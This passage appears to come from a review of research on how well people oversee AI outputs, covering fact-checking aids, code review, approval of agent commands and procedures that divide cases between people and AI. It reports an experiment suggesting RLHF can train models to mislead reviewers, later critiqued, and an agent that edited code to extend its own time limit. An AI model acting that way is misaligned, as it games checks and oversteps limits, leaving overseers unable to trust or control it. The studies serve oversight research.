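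The rates in the table imply a d′ of about 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. So the groups were almost equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones, and the main effect of the explanation was to make people more willing to accept answers. The explanation group's c was about 1.2, compared with 0.4 for the article and 0.1 for the passages. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy, at about 95%, while missing 60% of the errors.

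This was a harsh test of explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had instructed that model to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped participants more.

What people saw hardly affected their accuracy on short facts, such as where a study took place, but for lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the explanation. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary should mention, so passages are a good substitute for the document only when the answer is in one place.

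*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2024) used signal detection theory to study the same kind of work in two online experiments. One varied what people learned before checking, and the other varied how the screen presented the extracted information. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. Neither these experiments nor the one by Irons and colleagues measured how accurately people extract the facts by themselves, so they can't show whether checking the AI's table is more accurate than filling it in by hand.

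### Helping people check stronger models

Developers need people to judge AI answers that draw on more knowledge than those people have. One response is to give them an AI assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Their assistant searched the web, picked quotations, reasoned about each claim and judged whether the sentence was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, while people working without it were right 75.1%.

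The assistant also gave a confidence score. On the 280 sentences where the score was 62% or lower, its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Jain and colleagues therefore gave these sentences to people and used the AI's verdicts for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tested nine ways of showing people the assistant's work on the difficult sentences. Only one significantly raised average accuracy, and it left out the assistant's reasoning and verdict.

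| Accuracy of people who saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |

People who see only search results and quotations are making a direct judgement with better evidence, rather than reviewing the AI's verdict. When they judged the difficult sentences this way and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

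In a later round, the same pool of people had more practice and, without help, were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later.

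Another approach is to show people several possible answers, so that they have to choose instead of just agreeing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Almost all the benefit came from questions the model got right, where people gained 17.4 points. The gain on questions it got wrong was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

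Results were worse in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Each figure below is the accuracy of a three-person majority vote on items the model got wrong.

| Help from the AI | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's three likeliest answers, with reasons | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's breakdown of the question into smaller ones | 36.2% | 21.8% |

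People corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but their accuracy on items that the models got right rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, so overall accuracy barely changed. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time in two of the datasets. They didn't know which answer the model ranked first, so deference to its ranking can't explain this. The wrong answer may have been more convincing. The researchers didn't design the study to isolate the effect of the help, so differences between the groups may account for some of the drop in corrections.

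In Xu and colleagues' tests, breaking a question into smaller ones raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but made no difference when people had to decide whether an AI was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues think the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation and not about whether the AI was misleading anyone. A reviewer who relies on an AI to divide up the work may never look at the part that matters.

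### Training on what reviewers approve

Reviewers' mistakes can also affect the next model. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of answers, so that the model produces more of what people rate highly. If people approve wrong answers that look right, the model may learn to produce more of them.

An influential experiment appeared to show that training a model on human feedback can make its wrong answers harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check answers from small models before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check an answer about a story of several thousand words, and ten students had ten minutes to check a program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved more of their wrong answers. On the stories, approval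 of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one training method and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programs, it rose by 18 percentage points.

In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Wen and colleagues then trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, the model produced more programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the students wrote.

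Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code. The training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. A model can still learn to sound convincing from such examples, even if it can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the bugs and used a newer model, the model learned to answer correctly more than 70% of the time, and they found no sign that it was learning to mislead.

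They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not dispute the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The critique also doesn't change the finding that hurried people approved many wrong answers. But the experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading.

### Code review

Software developers reviewed each other's work long before AI. A developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, and a colleague reads the changed lines, the description and the test results before approving it. Now AI writes much of the code, and reviewers have more to read.

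He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The developers did so within ten months. The company's total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
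| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all. To tell which, we'd need to know how many faults the code contained. A study by He and colleagues used reversions, where developers undo a change, as a rough guide to this. The share of pull requests that were reversions fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

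He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence that reviewers were catching errors. Developers revert a change only when they notice a fault, and they fix many of those faults with a new change instead. Reversions also miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The share of reversions fell even though their number per developer rose 1.4 times, because pull requests rose 1.8 times. If quality did hold up, the AI reviewers or the developers' own checks may be the reason.

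Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in projects for AI research. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on both AI-written and other code. This suggests that people were reading less closely, though cleaner code would also lead to fewer comments.

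Reviewers say they have become less thorough since AI began writing code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others. Those who had worked before then compared the two periods.

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
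| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

These are impressions, and only about 9% of those invited chose to answer. But the interviews help to explain these impressions. Reviewers used to decide how closely to read partly by who had written the code. One said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the author has checked. Authors also used to be able to explain their choices, but some now reply that the AI did it and they left it that way.

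Another developer described an AI-written change that fixed its target problem but broke the way almost everyone views their mail. The team noticed the fault only after approving the change. As with the missing penalty clause, reviewers could not have found the fault by looking only at the output they were given.

Most of the developers surveyed had used AI to review code, and 78% of those who answered the question said it improved the quality of their reviews. But people who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads may have led people to adopt it, so AI review may still save time.

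### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents carry out tasks by running commands and changing files, so a mistake can do damage before anyone sees a finished result. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each command or change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

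Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An acceptance rate alone doesn't measure accuracy, because the 3% they reject could be the dangerous commands or harmless ones.

A test that used commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, a site for software developers, reports that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Hightower (2026) attributes these figures to Anthropic's own study. People stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

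In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most of its subscribers. The company has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and it reports that business users of the automatic mode submit about 25% more pull requests. The detection rates also leave out how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. Still, a safeguard that misses more than 86% of dangerous commands is poor.

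People may do better when they review a whole plan. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and concludes that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. A simpler explanation for some of the gap between plans and single commands is that a plan involves choices on which the user may have a different preference, so people will reject many plans that are safe.

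Better evidence comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where people judged whether agents' plans were safe. Without help, a majority vote of three people correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. This fell to 81.2% with one kind of AI help and 84.9% with the other. These people only had to judge the plan, whereas a programmer approving commands is trying to get other work done.

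An agent may also depart from a plan after its user has approved it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an agent that Sakana AI built to run scientific experiments. When experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who checked only the plan or the final result could have missed this. Passi and Singh, who studied the use of agents in a biology laboratory, argue that users also need to see the intermediate steps and be able to stop the agent in time. But they acknowledge that an agent is much less useful if its user has to review every action.

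## Asking for the person's judgement before or apart from the AI's

A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer can't judge the case as if she hadn't. An organisation that wants her own opinion has to ask for it before showing her the AI's answer, or not show her the answer at all. It can also let the AI decide some cases alone and have people decide the rest.

### Judging first, then revising

The smallest change is to have the person record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and then decide whether to revise that judgement. Someone who has already worked through a case should find it easier to notice when the AI's answer doesn't fit the case.

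*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested this. In the first, 150 people each read about three crimes, with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. An invented AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and its third rating was wrong. About half the participants gave their own judgement and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. The rest did the same in the opposite order.

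| Share of people who were right when the AI was wrong | Own judgement first | AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| In their own judgement | 66% | 37% |
| After confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

The top row shows how much harm the wrong rating did by comparing people who had not yet seen it with people who had. The bottom row shows whether judging first protected people once they saw the rating. The difference in that row is only nine percentage points and could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. After seeing its ratings, 31.3% of those who judged first got all three of those cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

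Few people simply accepted the AI's wrong rating. In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 who judged first did. But anyone who changed the rating could choose a high, medium or low probability, and 32 of the 74 chose medium, which counted as wrong. Many seem to have compromised between their own correct judgement and the AI's rating. The screen may have encouraged this, because people used it to confirm or change the AI's rating rather than their own.

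Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment. Buçinca and colleagues asked people about the carbohydrates in meals. Those who judged first did better when the AI was wrong, though they still accepted some of its mistakes.

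Clinicians who judge first seem to change their answers too rarely, which is the opposite problem from Agudo's participants. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) asked more than 300 medical professionals for a diagnosis, showed them an AI's, and then asked for a final one. The study covered knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy.

The paper's summary gives an average accuracy gain of 2 percentage points, while its pooled analysis gives 3.5 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1). Accuracy rose even in two settings where the AI was less accurate than the average clinician. Some of the gain may come from clinicians looking at each case twice, since the study compares their first and final diagnoses.

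In a study by Cabitza and colleagues, clinicians kept their first diagnosis 72% of the time when the AI disagreed with it. The study's figures imply that they kept a right diagnosis roughly five times as often as they gave it up for the AI's wrong one. But they also kept a wrong diagnosis nearly twice as often as they switched to the AI's right one. The researchers conclude that holding on to wrong first answers is a bigger obstacle than automation bias.

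That conclusion may apply mainly to this procedure, because a clinician who has just committed to a diagnosis has a reason to defend it. *The Devil's Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 specialists in physical rehabilitation, argues that late AI advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior experts' professional identity.

*From tool to teammate* (2026), by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, describes a trial in which 70 clinicians gave their opinion on cases either before or after seeing an AI's. The AI then wrote a synthesis of the two opinions. They report accuracy of 85% when the AI's opinion came first, 82% when the clinician's came first, and 75% when clinicians had only traditional resources. Judging first was therefore better than working without AI, but there was no sign that it was better than seeing the AI's opinion first.

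The order also affected the AI, which often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it went second, even though the researchers had instructed it to reason independently. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, all three of the clinician's first diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion that repeats the first can't correct it, so a hospital that wants an independent check should also withhold the clinician's answer from the AI.

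Judging first makes most sense when the person is at least as accurate as the AI, because her reluctance to switch to the AI's answer then does little harm to accuracy. If the AI is much better, the same reluctance can make the final answers much less accurate than the AI's own. The procedure also saves no time on the judgement itself, since someone still has to decide every case directly.

### Calling in a second person when the first disagrees with the AI

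Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide, using AI to flag their possible mistakes, and having someone else settle the disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* evaluates a similar procedure for yes-or-no cases, called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person makes the final decision by judging the case directly.

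The researchers compared the tie-break procedure with ordinary review in ten existing datasets, which contain 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The topics included skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos, news headlines and the risk of rearrest. The tie-break procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with an average gain of 4.45 points.

However, the tie-breaks in these datasets were simulated. The researchers took people who had judged the cases without AI, paired them in every possible way, and calculated how often each pair and the AI would have reached the right answer. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which might make her more careful or less sure of herself.

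Simple formulas show why a second person might help. Let p be each person's unaided accuracy and q the AI-alone accuracy, and assume that everyone errs independently:

tie-break accuracy = p·q + p·(1 − q)·p + (1 − p)·q·p

review accuracy = p·q + p·(1 − q)·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·q·h

As before, h is the chance that a person who is wrong takes the AI's right advice, and f is the chance that a person who is right takes its wrong advice.

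Across the ten datasets, h was 0.34 and f was 0.20. If p and q are both 0.80, review is right 82.2% of the time (0.640 + 0.128 + 0.054) and the tie-break is right 89.6% of the time (0.640 + 0.128 + 0.128). The whole difference comes from cases where the first person is wrong and the AI is right. A reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 34% of those cases, while an independent second person gets 80% of them right.

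The simulated tie-breakers did worse than this, because cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too. They chose the AI's answer 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. People who received the AI's advice resisted its wrong answers 80% of the time. The table applies these rates to 100 typical cases. The first person and the AI disagree in 34 of them.

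| Right answers where the first person and the AI disagree | First person alone | Review | Tie-break | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (21 cases) | 0 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21 |
| AI wrong (13 cases) | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| All 34 cases | 13 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21 |

On these rounded averages, the tie-break was more accurate than review but only about as accurate as accepting every AI answer. It also let through more of the AI's errors than review did. An organisation that wants people mainly to catch AI errors might therefore prefer review, even though more of its final answers would be wrong.

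The tie-breakers were hardly better than the reviewers at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The rates imply a d′ of 0.48 for tie-breakers and 0.43 for reviewers. Tie-breakers did better mainly because they sided with the AI more often, and it was right in most disagreements. Reviewers could have closed much of the gap by switching to the AI's answer more readily. In six of the ten datasets, they had already judged the same cases without AI, so reviewers might switch more readily in a workplace where the AI's answer arrives with the case.

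The extra accuracy also requires more work. The procedure needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in about 34% on average. It gained 4.45 right answers per 100 cases, so each additional right answer took nearly eight extra judgements. That could be worthwhile for cancer diagnosis but not for beer reviews.

Where several people already judge each case, the procedure can save work instead. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a majority vote of three people in six datasets, counting the third person's judgement only when the first two disagreed. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. Breast screening is an obvious candidate, since European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram.

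An organisation can also choose which mistakes the AI makes. If it sets the AI to answer "cancer" every time, a single radiologist's "cancer" is enough to recall a woman. If it sets the AI never to answer "cancer", both radiologists have to suspect cancer before she is recalled. Settings in between allow a compromise between missed cancers and unnecessary recalls.

The results depend heavily on who breaks the ties. In five of the studies behind *Beyond AI advice*, people could be ranked by their unaided accuracy. When someone from the weakest third broke the ties, the results were 1 to 3 percentage points worse than with review, but when someone from the strongest third did, they were about 6 to 17 points better. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors judge first and reserve senior doctors for the disagreements.

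The tie-break procedure can also be less accurate than having people review the AI's answer when the task is too hard for everyone. People working alone could tell whether hotel reviews were fake only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A tie-breaker who does little better than guessing rejects many of the AI's correct answers. The procedure was still 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer, but it was 6 points less accurate than people who also knew how accurate the AI was, presumably because they were more willing to follow it.

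Beating the AI alone is harder. Under this procedure, the AI's answer stands unless two people independently reject it. The AI alone did better than the procedure in all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets, even where it was only slightly more accurate than people. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, two people who agree are right 94% of the time, so they should improve on any AI that is less accurate than that. But people often make the same mistakes, so the second person's agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

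### Letting confident AI answers stand

If an AI is usually right when it is confident, people may need to check only the cases where it is unsure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the study of radiologists reading chest X-rays.

Participants decided whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true, and likewise at other levels.

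In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement, so the researchers could compare people with the AI at each level of its confidence. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, its answer was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When the AI gave a statement about a 24% chance, answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time, while people were right about 73% of the time. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, so the researchers left those statements to people and let the AI decide the rest.

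In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried several arrangements, with eight statements under each. The times below are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided counted as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
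| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI gave better results than either review or the AI alone, and took less than half as much human time as review. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made no significant difference, although the range of uncertain statements was slightly narrower when the probability was hidden. People could therefore judge those statements directly with little loss. A statistical formula that combined each person's estimate with the AI's reached 75.3%, so dividing the statements came close to the best possible use of both.

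Review fell short mainly because reviewers were overconfident in their own conclusions. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised reviewers' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists' main problem had been giving too little weight to the AI's evidence. The researchers suggest professionals may understand their own abilities better than amateurs do, but be more suspicious of outside advice.

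People can add less when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage results to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The AI alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of statements. They predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people reviewed the AI's answers, and rise only to 86.7% if the AI decided most statements and left 13.9% to people.

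These predictions assume that people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model produced it. The 86.4% figure is probably too low. The researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

Dividing cases by the AI's confidence works only if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If a tool is confident about a wrong drug dose, nobody checks it, whereas a reviewer would have some chance of catching the mistake. Having a person review every answer could then work better, especially if confident errors are the most harmful ones. The organisation also needs cases with known answers to set the cut-offs, and has to recheck the cut-offs when the tool or the cases change. Where the law requires a person to make every decision, the organisation can't treat the AI's confident answers as final. In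 the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement without automation was to show people the AI's probability every time, although a simpler three-level signal worked about equally well.

To find out whether errors are going unnoticed in cases where the AI is confident, an organisation could have people judge a small random sample of those cases without seeing the AI's answers. Where the people and the AI disagree, the organisation would still have to establish the true answer, since the people might be wrong.
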